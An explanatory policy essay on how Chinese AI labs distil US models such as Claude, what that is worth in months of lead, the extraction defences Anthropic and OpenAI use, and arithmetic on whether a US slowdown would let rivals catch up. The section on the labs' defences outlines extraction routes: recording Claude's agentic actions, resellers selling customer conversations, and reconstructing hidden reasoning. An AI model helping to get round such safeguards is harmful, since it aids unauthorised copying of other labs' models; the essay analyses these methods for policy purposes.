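The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs would trail US labs by 13 months based on compute alone, and that distillation cuts about 6.5 months from that gap. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, distillation is worth two doublings, which 80,000 Hours describes as having four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

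IFP calibrated its figure partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from R1. Epoch AI's article gives these scores for R1 and three of the smaller models, which DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
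| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. Ho found that matching the distilled models without distillation would have taken several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Any single figure for the value of distillation depends on which skills it counts. DeepSeek also had full access to its own model's reasoning, while a lab copying Claude doesn't have full access to Claude's. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it. IFP's factor of four fits that guess, but both rest on little evidence.

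Some researchers think distillation matters less. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a stronger model's answers can clash with what the weaker one has already learned, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own architectural changes. ChinaTalk, however, thinks 6.5 months is probably too low for drafting as a whole, because Chinese labs gain from more than distillation.

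ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs, now six or seven months behind American ones, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. This relies on IFP's comparison of the top labs' compute. If whole countries were compared instead, almost none of the estimated effect would be attributed to distillation. A reasonable working figure is that following American labs closes about half the gap that would otherwise exist, but the true share could be far smaller.

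### What the labs have done to stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and both use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, so distillers pay even for failed attempts. It says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

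Cutting the data that Chinese labs collect for distillation by 99 percent rather than 90 percent could be decisive. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion tokens, more than twice the estimate for R1, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of that estimate. Distilling a newer model for difficult programming work probably takes more data than distilling R1 did, so even a 90 percent cut may hurt.

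Programming is also where hiding a model's reasoning does the least to prevent copying. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action. A Chinese lab can record those actions, check whether the finished program works and train its own model on the successes. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

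The measures seem to have slowed some Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed person who blamed better safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and reports that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. The new limits on renting chips make the safeguards' separate effect hard to measure.

Blocking distillation costs American labs money they could otherwise spend on compute. Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times, though it could recover some of that if the measures keep cheap Chinese copies from taking its customers.

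### When the leader slows, does the rival?

Amodei warns that American labs can slow down only by the amount of their lead. This assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace, which *America First* and ChinaTalk question. If Chinese labs depend on American ones for even part of their progress, American labs may be able to slow down by much more than their lead.

Suppose the leader gains 15 index points a year and the rival is seven months, or 8.75 points, behind. The leader then slows to 10 points a year. If the rival keeps gaining 15, it closes the gap by five points a year and draws level in 21 months. If it owes half its speed to the leader, it slows to 12.5 points a year and needs 42 months. For a rival that owes a share s of its speed to the leader, the general formula is:

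months to draw level = 12 × 8.75 / [(1 − s) × (15 − leader's new speed)]

| Share of the rival's speed owed to the leader | Rival's speed if the leader slows to 10 | Time to draw level | Time to draw level if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 21 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 13.75 | 28 months | 9 months |
| Half | 12.5 | 42 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 11.25 | 84 months | 28 months |
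| All | 10 | Never | Never |

IFP's estimate is about the gap between American and Chinese labs, but it can support the assumption that Chinese labs owe half their speed to American ones. Suppose Chinese labs working alone would be 14 months behind and gain 15 points a year, and learning from American labs always closes half the gap. Their score is then always midway between the American score and the one they would have reached alone. If American labs slow to 10 points a year, the Chinese score rises by 12.5 points a year. Chinese labs catch up in 42 months, the same time they would have taken without any help.

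During the slowdown, the gap in months would be misleading. In the 42-month case, the rival takes 8.4 months to reach the score at which the leader began to slow, so the measured gap has widened from seven months to 8.4, even though the difference in scores has shrunk from 8.75 points to 7. Officials who watched only the gap in months might think for most of a year that slowing down had not reduced the lead.

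### Could the United States slow down alone?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that the United States could regulate the pace of AI without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. One policy it considered would limit how much compute American labs use, or how much they use AI in research. The other would let labs keep building but require them to wait longer before releasing each new model.

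IFP's figures support the claim about compute. If American labs gave up half their compute, their advantage over Chinese labs would fall from 16 times to eight times, and the lead expected from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation lets Chinese labs close half of that lead, the actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about five, a modest loss for giving up half the compute. This estimate assumes that China doesn't add chips faster than the United States afterwards.

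Delaying releases would sacrifice less of the real lead. If American labs held their models back for six extra months, Chinese labs would have nothing newer to copy during that time. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, the American labs could keep improving their models in private, so this isn't pacing. A public gap of seven months would also shrink to about one before the lack of new models affected Chinese labs. That could alarm officials who, as Qian argues, already doubt that any lead is large enough.

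If US labs slowed down, Chinese labs wouldn't slow down immediately, because they could keep learning for months from models and methods that were already public. If the rival in the illustration kept its full speed for the first seven months and then slowed to 12.5, it would catch up in 35 months instead of 42.

Chinese labs can also choose to stop relying on US models. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to overtake it. The Information reported that the motive was to avoid angering the White House. Zhang admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but ByteDance has other income and can withstand this more easily than Z.ai or Moonshot. A lab that builds its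 own training systems may fall behind at first and then improve faster. If Chinese labs increased the rate at which they could improve on their own from 15 points a year to 18, they would catch up in about 26 months.

This makes it awkward to recommend both blocking distillation and slowing down, as many supporters of pacing do. In the illustration, a rival that lost all American help would eventually fall 14 months behind, but it would then keep its own speed of 15 whatever the leader did. If the leader slowed to 10 at that point, the rival would catch up in 42 months, the same time as with help. Cutting off help would give the leader a bigger margin for most of that period, which could matter in a crisis, but no more time before losing first place.

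The most serious objection to ChinaTalk's claim is that automated research could undermine its assumption of constant speeds. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a rival that has nearly caught up might pass the leader before anyone could react. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026). Chinese researchers have suggested that labs which rely on distillation may lack the infrastructure for automated research. Ho, like Parrack, expects automated research to favour labs with more compute. US labs have that advantage only while they are allowed to use their chips for this work, which ChinaTalk's first policy would restrict.

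ChinaTalk therefore makes a much stronger case for a moderate slowdown of a year or two than for a complete stop. In every row of the table, the leader stays ahead for at least 21 months if it slows to two thirds of its old speed, but its lead may last as little as seven months if it stops. These estimates also assume that nobody steals an unreleased model.

Export controls would let US labs sustain a moderate slowdown for longer by setting back what Chinese labs can do alone. If the controls delayed that work by another three months, Chinese labs would need 51 months to catch up instead of 42. Each month of delay gives US labs three more months at the slower pace, so even a small effect could be useful to a government that had decided to slow down.
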